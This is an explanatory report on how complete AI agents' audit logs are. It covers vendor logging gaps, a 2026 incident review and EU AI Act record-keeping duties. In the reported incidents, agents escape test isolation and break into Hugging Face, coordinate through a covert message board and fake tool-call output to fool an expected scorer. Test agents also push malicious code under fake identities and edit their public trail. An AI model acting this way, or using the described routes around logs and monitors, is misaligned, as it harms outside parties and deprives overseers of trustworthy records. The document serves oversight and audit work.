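The method assumes that the two systems miss commands independently, so a command missing from one log is no more likely than any other command to be missing from the second. This will often be false for agents. Suppose the agent also ran 50 commands through the machine's scheduler, where neither the harness nor a monitor that follows only the agent's descendant processes would record them. The counts would still be 80, 75 and 60, so the estimate would still be 100. If that estimate was right for the other commands, the agent ran 150 in total, and 55 are in neither log.

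An agent trying to avoid detection would look for this kind of route. A low estimate is therefore weak evidence that little is missing, and it can't support a claim that every action complied. A high estimate is more useful because it indicates that either both logs have large gaps or the records were matched incorrectly.

Missed matches push the estimate up. If 10 of the 60 shared commands fail to match because the two systems record the file names differently, the overlap falls to 50 and the estimate rises to 120. The logs would then seem to contain 105 different commands, leaving an estimated 15 in neither log. Invented entries in the harness log also raise the estimate, because nothing in the other log matches them.

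An auditor can partly test the assumption with a third record. If 5 percent of commands really are in neither log, about 2 of every 40 commands that left a trace at a target service should be missing from both. If the auditor finds 12 missing, the two logs probably tend to miss the same commands, and those 12 are a good place to start looking for the route that bypasses both logs.

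## Gaps found in deployed audit logs

Dai and colleagues could keep a second record because they ran the harnesses themselves. A company that buys an agent product often has only the vendor's log and the vendor's description of what it contains. Researchers and customers who compared logs with their descriptions have found missing records, records without important details, and at least one record with the wrong label.

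### Four unrecorded changes in Copilot Studio

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's product for building custom agents. Its audit log covers both changes to an agent and conversations with it. An auditor may need both, because an agent's behavior depends partly on its settings at the time. Microsoft publishes a list of the changes it logs and says this logging is "enabled by default on all tenants" (a tenant is one customer's separate area of the service).

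Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, describes how Datadog Security Labs tested that list. The researchers were studying a phishing technique when they noticed that some changes to an agent's settings left no record. They created a new agent and made several changes that Microsoft listed as logged. After 30 minutes, the log contained only two kinds of event, one for the agent's creation and one for general calls to the service. The researchers allowed 24 hours for late records to arrive, but none did. Four kinds of change were missing:

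| Change to the agent | August–September 2025 | October 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication settings | No record | Recorded | Inconsistent |
| App Insights settings, which control a more detailed log | No record | Recorded | Inconsistent |
| Sharing with other users | No record | Recorded | No new fault reported |
| Publishing a new version | No record | Recorded | No new fault reported |

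App Insights can store an agent's conversations. If that log stopped, an auditor would look for a record of a settings change to find out whether somebody had turned it off.

The researchers observed the gaps from 29 August to 25 September 2025 but don't know when the gaps began. Microsoft reproduced the fault by 15 September, rated it "important" and fixed it by 5 October. Ten days later, the researchers confirmed that all four events appeared in the log. They had also reported a fifth event, but Microsoft replied that its logging worked as intended and changed the documentation to match.

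On 13 November, the researchers reported that two of the four events were missing again. Microsoft said in December that it was working on another fix, due by 15 January. On 16 January, one of the two events was appearing some of the time. On 2 March 2026, Microsoft said that its engineers could not reproduce the problem. Both events were still unreliable when Knowles published the account on 10 March.

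Datadog sells monitoring software, including detection rules for Copilot Studio, so it has an interest in publicizing gaps in Microsoft's logs. That interest is less of a concern for the original fault, which Microsoft reproduced and fixed, than for the later one, where the evidence comes mostly from Datadog's own tests.

A customer's test in *Copilot Studio Auditing* (sachinajjaplar, 2026), a post on Microsoft's community forum, offers some support. The customer reports changing an agent's authentication settings and finding a record of a changed icon instead. An auditor searching for authentication changes would have missed this one. Wrong labels might explain some of the inconsistent results after October, but probably not the original gaps, because the researchers reported only two kinds of event in the log at that time, and neither was an icon change.

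Datadog's rules search for the same two events that Knowles found unreliable, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that nobody changed the settings.

### File names missing from Microsoft 365 Copilot's records

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, can open a company's files to answer a question. In its July 2025 documentation, Microsoft said the audit record of each interaction included references to the files Copilot had used.

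That month, Zack Korman, the chief technology officer of the security-training company Pistachio, found that some records omitted them. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, he noticed that the log was unreliable while generating audit entries to test a feature his company was developing. He then found that he could cause the fault by asking Copilot to summarize a file without including a link to it. Copilot produced the summary, but the log didn't show that it had opened the file.

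Korman describes the log as empty, but Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) explains that the interaction did leave a record, which lacked the file's name. The log therefore had a gap in fidelity rather than coverage. A count of interactions would have looked correct, but nobody could have relied on the log to find out who had read a particular file through Copilot.

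The usual record of file access would not have filled the gap. Microsoft logs a file-access event under the user's name when the user opens a file directly, but logs only the Copilot interaction when Copilot opens the file for the user. Korman considers this correct, since the user didn't open the file, but it leaves the auditor without a file-access entry to compare with the Copilot entry.

By Korman's account, he reported the fault on 4 July, and Copilot's behavior had changed by 10 July. Microsoft later told him to expect a full fix on 17 August. It declined to issue a CVE, the public identifier that security teams use to track a vulnerability, because customers did not need to install anything and because it had rated the fault "important", not "critical". Korman accepts that the second reason fits Microsoft's policy but disagrees with the policy. On 14 August, Microsoft told him it had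 no plans to inform customers.

Korman's account gives no sign that the fix restored the missing names. If a record from before the fix lists no files, Copilot may have used none or the log may have omitted them. A customer unaware of the fault would assume that Copilot used none. The affected period may also be long. heise online's *AI assistant* reports that Michael Bargury, founder of an AI start-up, described the problem at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, almost a year before Korman found it.

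After the fix, Office 365 for IT Pros asked Copilot to summarize a document without including a link to it, and found the file's details in the audit record. The result is encouraging, but it is only one test, and Korman first noticed the fault because it was intermittent.

### Records that customers must turn on or pay for

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers a tool gateway called AgentCore Gateway. By default, AWS's audit service, CloudTrail, records changes to the gateway but not the requests that pass through it. AWS classes those requests as data events, which CloudTrail records only if the customer turns them on, pays extra and sets up storage for the records. AWS warns that a busy gateway can produce thousands of records in a short time and advises customers to consider how long to leave the logging on.

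These paid records are still incomplete. According to AWS's *Understanding Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway CloudTrail events*, CloudTrail removes the contents of requests and responses. An auditor therefore couldn't use the records to check a rule about email recipients.

By default, CloudTrail records calls to Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for running models, according to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*. A customer who never changed the settings could therefore have a log entry for every call to the model but none for the tool requests that followed.

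Microsoft similarly includes audit records for its own AI applications in its standard audit service, but charges for each record of an interaction with a non-Microsoft application. The customer also has to turn on logging for non-Microsoft applications. If staff use both Copilot and a competitor's assistant, an auditor might find only the Copilot interactions in the company's log and conclude that nobody used anything else.

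Customers can also lose records by accident. Copilot Studio sends separate telemetry about conversations and tool calls to Microsoft's monitoring products. This telemetry leaves out sessions in which the user has not signed in, agents that serve more than one tenant, and agents with names longer than 42 characters, such as "Accounts Payable Invoice Checker (Production)". It also cuts off long tool arguments, which could remove the field that an auditor needs.

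AWS and Microsoft document these limits, but a company may not notice one until it investigates an incident, when it is too late to turn on the log that would have recorded it.

### Agents released before their audit records

In early 2026, Anthropic warned customers that activity in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, did not appear in the company's audit logs, data exports or Compliance API, which compliance staff use to retrieve records. Cowork stored conversation histories on users' own computers. Anthropic advised customers who needed audit trails not to enable Cowork for regulated work. Administrators could export OpenTelemetry data about tool use, but Anthropic told them that this did not replace audit logging.

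In Syracuse University's security assessment, *Claude Cowork*, the "most critical concern" is that the university would have had no central record of which files the agent opened or what it did with them.

Anthropic has since filled much of this gap. Its announcement, *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, describes session records for both products, in beta for Enterprise plan customers. The records include prompts, responses, tool calls and a verified user ID. They don't cover Claude Code on the web or sessions that run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. Anthropic specifies "web and MCP" tool calls, so it is unclear whether the records include every command that Claude Code runs on a user's machine. A customer could check by running a command through Claude Code and looking for it in the records.

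Microsoft also added some records late. itelio's *Microsoft 365 Admin Center* (2025) reproduces a notice that, between late October and mid-November 2025, Microsoft would start logging how administrators manage Copilot agents, such as when they deploy or update one. In tests in February 2026, Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (2026) found these records only for agents built in Copilot Studio, so an administrator who removed another type of agent would have left no such record.

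### Five causes of missing records

A vendor can also remove details that a log used to include. *Bedrock Slip*, by the security software company Sysdig, describes a case from 2024. Until 8 July, CloudTrail's records of requests that Bedrock rejected as invalid included an error code and message. While studying how attackers misuse Bedrock, Sysdig noticed that later records lacked them. In November, AWS told Sysdig that the logging it had observed was intended but not yet documented. A monitor that searched for the old error code could have stopped detecting these failures without anyone noticing.

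Records can also be lost between the agent and the log. Microsoft's *Agent 365 observability concepts* describes size and rate limits for agent telemetry and conditions under which the service drops it. A rate limit would be most likely to take effect when an agent is busiest. None of the cases above is a confirmed example of this kind of loss.

| Cause | Example | What the customer can do |
|---|---|---|
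| Never instrumented | Cowork before Anthropic added session records | Use another record, or keep the agent away from work that needs an audit trail |
| Off by default | Requests through the AWS gateway | Turn on the log before the agent starts work |
| Lost in transit | Possible under the limits on Agent 365 telemetry | Compare the number of records sent with the number that arrived |
| Logged without key fields | File names in Microsoft 365 Copilot's records | Check the contents of records, not just their number |
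| Changed by an update | Error details for Bedrock calls | Repeat tests after the product changes |

The Copilot Studio case doesn't clearly belong in any row. Microsoft may never have instrumented the four events, or an earlier update may have broken their logging. Knowles calls the later fault a regression, which suggests that an update caused it. But the two events in that fault were logged some of the time, which would also fit records being lost in transit. Microsoft has not given a cause.

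### Testing a log with known actions

Knowles and Korman both found gaps by doing something themselves and then looking for the record. An operator can run the same kind of test without access to the vendor's code:

1. Perform an action that the vendor says it logs, and write down the time, the account and the details.
2. Wait as long as the vendor says a record can take to arrive.
3. Retrieve everything logged for that account during the test, since a record may have the wrong label.
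4. Check that the record has the fields an auditor would need.
5. Repeat the test after each update, and regularly in between, because a vendor can change a cloud service without telling customers.

This avoids the problem of the unknown total, because the tester knows how many actions took place. If the tester makes 50 changes and finds records of 46, the log covers 92 percent of those changes.

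One successful test is weak evidence that a log is complete if the fault is intermittent. If a service loses one record in five at random, a single test has an 80 percent chance of missing the fault. The chance of finding at least one gap in $n$ tests is $1 - 0.8^n$, so 14 tests would expose the fault about 96 percent of the time. A rarer fault would take many more tests to find.

A customer who tested Copilot Studio in mid-October 2025 could have found all four events in the log, but by mid-November two of them were logged unreliably. To catch such failures, an operator could have a program change a setting on an unused agent every night and raise an alarm if the record doesn't arrive. The program would need to search for the record by its contents, because a wrongly labeled entry might otherwise cause a false alarm.

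A successful test also shows only that logging worked under the conditions tested. Copilot Studio can record audit events only for users who have a Microsoft 365 license, and its logging excludes some of the channels through which people can reach an agent. A licensed administrator might find every record of their own activity while the log omitted an unlicensed colleague's. Microsoft could have failed to reproduce the later Copilot Studio fault for a similar reason, if the fault affected only some tenants.

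These tests also depend on what the vendor has promised. Microsoft lists its Copilot Studio events by name, so anyone can check whether each one is logged. If a vendor promises only "comprehensive logging", a tester must first decide which actions should be logged. The number of published faults is therefore a poor guide to which vendor has the best records.

### A scan of six open-source projects

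Nian and colleagues report that Agent Audit, a scanner that reads code without running it, produced 617 findings across six open-source projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. About 64 percent of the findings concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it. The scanner rated 269 findings critical and put 134 in its highest confidence tier. It looks for security faults, not missing records, though the researchers present the results as evidence that agents are not ready for audits.

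Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the findings don't measure auditability directly, but argue that a system with such basic faults is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. This is plausible where a fault would let an attacker run commands and edit the log. But whether a tool checks its input doesn't determine whether it records its calls. A scan of the code also can't establish that a record reached the log. Researchers found SWE-agent's lost tool calls, for example, only by running it.

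## What the records showed in the agent incidents of 2026

Unlike a tester who changes a setting and then looks for the record, investigators of a real incident don't know what the log should contain. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and accessed a Medicare portal. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that agents in its own tests had targeted real people and organizations. Anthropic disclosed breaches by its models dating back to April.

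Each time, days or months passed before the operator found out or told anyone. A missing log entry is only one possible cause of such a delay:

- **Unrecorded:** no system made a record of the action.
- **Recorded but unread:** a record existed, but nobody looked at it.
- **Read but not attributed:** somebody noticed the action but didn't know whose agent was responsible.
- **Attributed but not reported:** the operator knew its agent was responsible but hadn't told the affected party.

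Recording more actions would shorten only the first kind of delay. If the delay happened because nobody read the records, the operator needs a better monitor or more people to respond to its alerts.

### How Hugging Face noticed the attack

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. They were supposed to stay in isolated test environments, but some reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13.

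Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, the company uses language models to pick out real signals from its security telemetry, and a combination of signals exposed the attack. The company shut the agents out on Monday, July 13. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Some signals may therefore have gone unread over the weekend, but the disclosure doesn't give the time of the first signal.

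The company then used language models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. The models reconstructed the timeline and identified the stolen credentials in hours, work that would usually have taken days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It had to switch to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. A company that plans to use a model to analyze its logs after an attack should check beforehand that the model's safeguards won't block them.

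*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions that Hugging Face was "able to recover". That phrase does not indicate how many actions Hugging Face could not recover.

On July 16, Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent system had attacked it, but not which model was behind the system or who ran it. The agents had used Hugging Face users' access tokens, which they had found exposed on the internet. A log of those tokens would have pointed to the users, not an agent.

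### How OpenAI made the connection

OpenAI published a technical report on August 26 that describes what its own monitoring had found and how its staff responded.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | A scan of its research network for open services | Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but let the run continue |
| July 5 | Unusual activity on a server that had failed under heavy use by agents | Staff found that agents had taken control of the server, and rebuilt it |
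| July 17 | Hugging Face's public disclosure | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data |
| July 19 | Unusual requests involving accounts and permissions | Staff traced them to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later |
| July 20 | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face |

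The July 20 conversation connected the two investigations. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials OpenAI had found, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account that OpenAI was examining. Neither company's records alone were enough to identify both the attacker and the target, but both sets of records contained these details, which served the same purpose as a correlation identifier. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives the same sequence, based on a talk by OpenAI at the Black Hat security conference.

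OpenAI made the connection nine days after the attack began and told Hugging Face the same day. It told the public on July 21. Almost all of the delay therefore came before OpenAI made the connection.

Agents' actions against OpenAI's own infrastructure set off the July 19 alert. OpenAI says those actions were not part of the events that led to the Hugging Face breach. Without them, OpenAI might have taken longer to find out about the breach. But Hugging Face already had the name of OpenAI's server, so it might have connected the breach to OpenAI on its own.

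Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier alerts as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The June 27 alert doesn't fit any of the four kinds of delay, because staff read it, traced it to an evaluation and decided that the run could continue. They had also discovered that agents were using the server as a message board. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board, or how much it mattered, when they dealt with the failed server a week later. A more complete log would not have helped with the decision to continue the run or with the leaders' lack of information.

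The agents' activity from July 11 to 19 is best described as recorded but unread. Their transcripts contained their commands and reasoning. OpenAI estimates that its present system for monitoring reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, which suggests that the evidence was in the transcripts. However, OpenAI developed its methods for reviewing transcripts knowing what had happened, so the system might do less well on an unfamiliar incident.

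### What outside investigators could reconstruct

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine its records over six days. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

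The researchers had two main records. The first was a copy of the part of the server that the agents had used as a message board, which held about 20 million files and folders. The agents began their messages with the letters "zz", and about 1.2 million of the files and folders began the same way. Many of these entries were fragments of larger files. The researchers pieced them together into about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, but some entries remained unclassified. The second record consisted of about 1,300 transcripts, each showing one agent's actions and reasoning.

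The researchers checked the transcripts against the board to estimate how much the transcripts lacked. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one, as an auditor does when testing whether records are complete. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts had small gaps, they estimated that the transcripts contained a bit over 90 percent of board activity. With a sample of 100, such estimates could be off by several percentage points.

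This test can't find agents that never used the board. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its experiments and selected most of the transcripts by searching for the board's location on the server. That search would have missed an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board, though the agent might have appeared in an earlier set of about 285 transcripts that OpenAI chose by looking for signs of the attack. The figure of 1,200 is therefore a count of agents known to have used the board, and more agents may have misbehaved on their own.

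Some records were missing or outside the investigation:

| What the researchers lacked | Why | What they did about it |
|---|---|---|
| The time of each action | The transcripts had only approximate start and end times | Estimated the times and checked the method against 20 exact ones |
| Some of the agents' activity | Resets of an agent's environment erased recent steps, and some transcripts ended early | Estimated the loss by tracing messages |
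| Messages sent elsewhere | Agents also used other parts of the server and outside services | Searched the transcripts, which indicated that these were a small minority |
| Board messages from before July 6 | OpenAI had moved to a new, empty server | Read one earlier transcript and relied on OpenAI's assurance that no critical step was missing |
| Events after July 13 | OpenAI had set the end date | Left them out |

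By July 19, the day before OpenAI copied the board, agents had gained enough control of the server that they could probably have edited or deleted messages. METR thinks it unlikely that they changed the board significantly but could not rule it out.

### Transcripts that agents had altered

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 percent, were also inaccurate because they contained tool calls the agents had faked, so the transcript showed one command while the machine ran another. In one case, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to return "SPOOFTEST". All the fakes METR found were small, obvious tests. The true number is probably higher, because the model that searched for them missed some known cases, and a more careful fake would be harder to detect.

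The agents wrote in their reasoning that they acted this way because they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI had not set up such a check. METR found no case in which an agent's stated reason was to fool a person.

OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that the transcripts it received contained altered output. The two organizations may be describing different logs or different attempts. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and neither report resolves the difference.

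Dai and colleagues altered a harness themselves to make its log false, but in this incident the agents did so. Zhao's assumption that the audited party never invents actions was therefore false in a real incident.

The agents seem to have made no comparable effort to disguise their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. In this incident, an agent's reasoning was therefore better evidence of what it was trying to do than the tool calls that followed.

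### The difficulty of reading so much

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in credits that OpenAI supplied for free. The model made mistakes that they did not catch for some time. It once overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another time it reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

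GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, accounting for about 5 percent of the agents. The researchers noticed no deliberate deception in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected it. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent's proposed change to Hugging Face's code was malicious and that the description of the change was deceptive.

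These problems affect the account of the agents' motives more than the count of agents, which rests largely on a simple text search. The investigators also disagree about the motives. Hugging Face concluded, in the account that Schneier quotes, that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test. OpenAI also describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test would be scored, since many of them were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. METR was in a better position to judge because it could read the agents' reasoning, although it depended on a model's summaries to do so, while Hugging Face had to infer a purpose from what the agents did on its systems.

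### The AI Security Institute's test runs

In July, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge for AI agents 122 times, using seven models and deliberately giving the agents internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 actions against real people or organizations outside the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. The most serious action was an attempt to get malicious code accepted into a public software project.

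The actions took place between July 25 and 28. On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. This record, made at the network exit, showed that something was wrong but not what the agent was doing. The team that ran the test started reading the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code. The team stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

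AISI says that its general security monitoring detected the traffic after the fact, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test live. This was therefore another case in which activity was recorded but the records went unread, here for up to three days. The delay could have been longer, because the alert depended on the agent's use of Tor. Most ordinary connections to GitHub, which hosts the software project, would have looked normal in a test that allowed internet access.

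The alert led the team to one run. AISI then reviewed all 122 runs, using automated scans and expert readers, to find out what else had happened. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* counts 212,840 messages, or about 1,700 per run. AISI is also checking past tests for similar behavior that nobody noticed at the time, which it can do only for tests whose records it kept.

A volunteer who helps maintain the software project refused the malicious code. AISI's summary doesn't say whether this happened before or after the alert, so the volunteer may have noticed the problem before AISI did. The agent had created fake identities to argue for its code, so the maintainer could not have known from the account names that the code came from a government test. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, so the project's public page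 was a poorer record of the agent's conduct than AISI's own records.

AISI told GitHub before publishing its report and worked with the company to notify the users whom the agents had contacted. AISI's summary doesn't say when it told GitHub, but METR's report of August 26 links to AISI's report, so GitHub must have known within about four weeks of the alert. The time between the alert and GitHub being told counts as "attributed but not reported". It may have been much shorter than four weeks, and some of it would have been spent identifying the users to notify.

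### The Medicare portal and Anthropic's disclosure

On June 18, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the US government's health insurance program for older people. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the government on September 10, 84 days after the access.

The first part of the delay, before OpenAI learned of the access, lasted between 44 and 74 days, depending on when in August it found out. The dates don't show whether the access left no record, whether nobody read the record, or whether somebody read it without recognizing an OpenAI agent. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI searched millions of old transcripts for signs of misbehavior. A search like that could have turned up the Medicare access, which would mean that the access was recorded but nobody had read the record. The timing alone is weak evidence for this.

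Another 10 to 40 days passed before OpenAI reported the access. During this time the access was attributed but not reported, provided that OpenAI knew from the start that its own agent was responsible. If it spent some of the time confirming that, better reporting could have saved fewer days.

Anthropic's disclosure is harder to classify. On July 30, the company announced that its models had breached outside organizations in incidents dating back to April, so the earliest occurred 91 to 120 days before the announcement. It is not clear from these dates when Anthropic discovered the breaches, or from which record. It is also not clear when the affected organizations learned of them, because Anthropic could have told them privately before the announcement.

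### Sorting the delays

| Incident | Period | Length | Kind of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach, at OpenAI | July 11 to 19 | 8 days | Recorded but unread |
| Hugging Face breach, at Hugging Face | July 13 to 20 | 7 days | Read but not attributed |
| AISI test runs | July 25 to 28 | Up to 3 days | Recorded but unread |
| AISI test runs, until GitHub knew | From July 28 | At most about 4 weeks | Attributed but not reported |
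| Medicare portal | June 18 to August | 44 to 74 days | Not settled |
| Medicare portal | August to September 10 | 10 to 40 days | Probably attributed but not reported |
| Anthropic's breaches | April to July 30 | 91 to 120 days | Not settled |

In the two incidents with detailed reports, OpenAI and AISI both had transcripts of what their agents had done, so missing records don't explain the delay. Both started reading the relevant transcripts only after a security alert about something else or about a single symptom. A monitor that read the transcripts as the agents worked would probably have saved these organizations more time than any new log.

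Unrecorded actions may be more common than they are in the table, because an incident can appear there only if somebody found out about it, which usually requires a record somewhere. The sample also comes mostly from tests, where the operator saves a transcript of each run to score the agent. A business that uses an agent for everyday work may record much less.

### Changes to monitoring

OpenAI had previously focused more on monitoring the reasoning of the coding agents its staff used than on monitoring research runs such as these tests. It now aims to monitor reasoning on every workload in which a model has access to tools. It has already extended this monitoring to reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained using rewards, and to tests of its most capable models. The monitors check the agent's available reasoning, tool calls and sequences of activity for signs of deception, data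 theft or attempts to get around security.

OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something concerning, and the most serious alerts go to someone on call at any hour. If the staff on call can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. If this rule had applied on June 27, and OpenAI had classed the alert as serious enough, the staff who let the ExploitGym run continue would have had to pause it. The notification time limit starts only when a monitor flags something, so it doesn't help with behavior that the monitor misses.

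OpenAI is also adding sensors to detect suspicious behavior on the machines the agents run on, and a common set of records of network activity, permissions and system changes. OpenAI could compare these records with an agent's transcript, which could help expose faked tool calls. It is also deciding who can approve notifying an affected party. This could shorten delays like the one at the end of the Medicare case, although OpenAI has not committed to a deadline in its report.

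AISI is introducing monitoring that can flag or block actions outside a test while it is running. It will also require a reason for giving agents internet access, which had been the default in this kind of test. The second change should make the network record easier to use, because an unexpected connection stands out more when few connections are allowed.

OpenAI's plan depends heavily on reasoning that a monitor can understand. The agents in the Hugging Face breach wrote openly about cheating, but later models, such as the harder-to-monitor GPT-6 Astra, may not. OpenAI has tested some of its other safeguards on transcripts from the breach. In preliminary experiments, a second model that reviews risky tool calls before they run would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript. OpenAI's report gives no false-alarm rate for this reviewer or the reasoning monitors. That rate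 will matter if the monitors cover every workload with tools, because staff who receive too many false alarms may again decide that a run can continue.

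## How law, privacy and cost decide what is recorded

OpenAI and AISI could review transcripts of their earlier tests after the incidents of 2026 because they had saved them. A company that uses an agent for everyday work has less reason to keep so much detail, and its transcripts may contain a lot of data about customers and staff. EU law will require a minimum level of record-keeping for some agents.

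### The logging duties in the EU AI Act

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must be able to record events that help people identify risks or substantial changes to the system, follow its performance once it is on the market, and monitor it in use.

Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. According to the text published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organization, the period must suit the system's purpose, so it may have to be longer, and other laws, especially data protection law, can override it. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organization that uses the system, according to *Record-Keeping*,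 unfinished compliance notes from the company BAUER GROUP. Both articles concern logs the system has already generated, so keeping them can't make up for events the system never logged.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), makes 43 changes. It postpones Articles 12, 19 and 26 but leaves their wording unchanged. One reason for the delay, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is that the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late.

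An agent is classified as high-risk because of its use, not simply because it acts on its own. From December 2, 2027, the duties apply to a list of uses. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among them. From August 2, 2028, the duties also apply to AI in certain products under EU safety law. An agent that ranks job applicants would therefore probably need a log, but the invoice agent and the flight-booking agents probably would not.

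The amended Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2, 2030. The amendments also moved machinery to a list of products to which Article 12 does not directly apply. For other products, the Commission can limit the logging requirements where existing safety law gives equal protection.

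The amendments also let the EU's AI Office order a company to retain all the data the office considers necessary to check compliance. This power could matter more to an investigator than the six-month minimum. It covers most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. However, an order can't recover logs that the company has already deleted.

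### A legal log may not settle a claim

Suppose a company claims that a recruiter reviews every rejection its hiring agent makes. To check this, an auditor would need a list of all rejections and a record of who reviewed each one. Article 12 does not specifically require either. It lists minimum fields only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

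BAUER GROUP's notes present a similar list as the minimum for high-risk systems in general, but Article 12 does not support this. *Record Keeping*, a guide to the Act's engineering requirements, states that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. The guide connects Article 12 to practices such as tracking which datasets a developer used to train a model. Those records might help explain why the hiring agent favors some applicants but would not show whether a recruiter reviewed a rejection.

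Zhao notes that Article 12 requires recording but doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, or who should write them. The company could comply with the article and still rely on the agent's own note that somebody clicked "approve". Article 14 adds that people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits and stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much. Zhao points out that a log of confirmations isn't evidence of either ability. The Commission is due to issue guidelines on these articles, which could make the logging duty more specific.

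### Logging standards and the auditability principle

Two technical standards may also supply the detail. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, reached stage 50.20, the final vote on its text, on August 28, 2026. The European standards bodies listed their own draft on logging, prEN 18229-1, as "Under Approval" on September 29. Zhao had not been able to read either draft, so it is unclear whether they require fields such as an email's recipient. The European standard could have more legal weight. If the EU adopts it as a harmonized standard, authorities will presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers.

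After a scientific meeting in Singapore in May 2026, researchers, companies and government institutes also agreed on broader principles for managing agents. Under their principle of auditability, authorized people must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, during a run and afterwards. Developers should record inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including rejected plans. The company that deploys the agent should protect the log and use it to raise alerts. If several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep their trails consistent.

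This principle is voluntary and goes well beyond Article 12, which requires automatic recording and an appropriate level of traceability but doesn't mention tampering. The group says regulators are converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. Emirdag similarly associates Article 12 with tamper-resistant logging.

### The case against recording everything

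A full log of the hiring agent would contain applicants' addresses, employment histories and perhaps details of their health. A coding agent's log might contain passwords that the agent read from a file. A full log would also combine data that the company otherwise keeps in separate systems with separate access rules, so an intruder who could read the log might not need to break into any of those systems.

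Employers could also use the log to watch employees. If each employee has an agent, its records show what she asks for help with, how often she changes her instructions and when she stops work. Removing the text from the log doesn't fully prevent this. Emirdag warns that an agent's identifier and the times and sequence numbers of its actions are enough to reveal when and how often it is active. If the agent belongs to one person, this also reveals her working pattern.

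The amended AI Act leaves the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, in force. Under the GDPR, an organization may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, a principle called data minimization, and may not keep data in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires. The chance that someone may want the data one day is therefore a weak reason to collect or keep it.

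Data minimization doesn't always conflict with completeness, because what counts as complete depends on the policy being checked. To check that an agent emails only company addresses, the company needs to record the recipients of every email but not the text. If it writes down the policy first, it can justify each field it records and leave out the rest.

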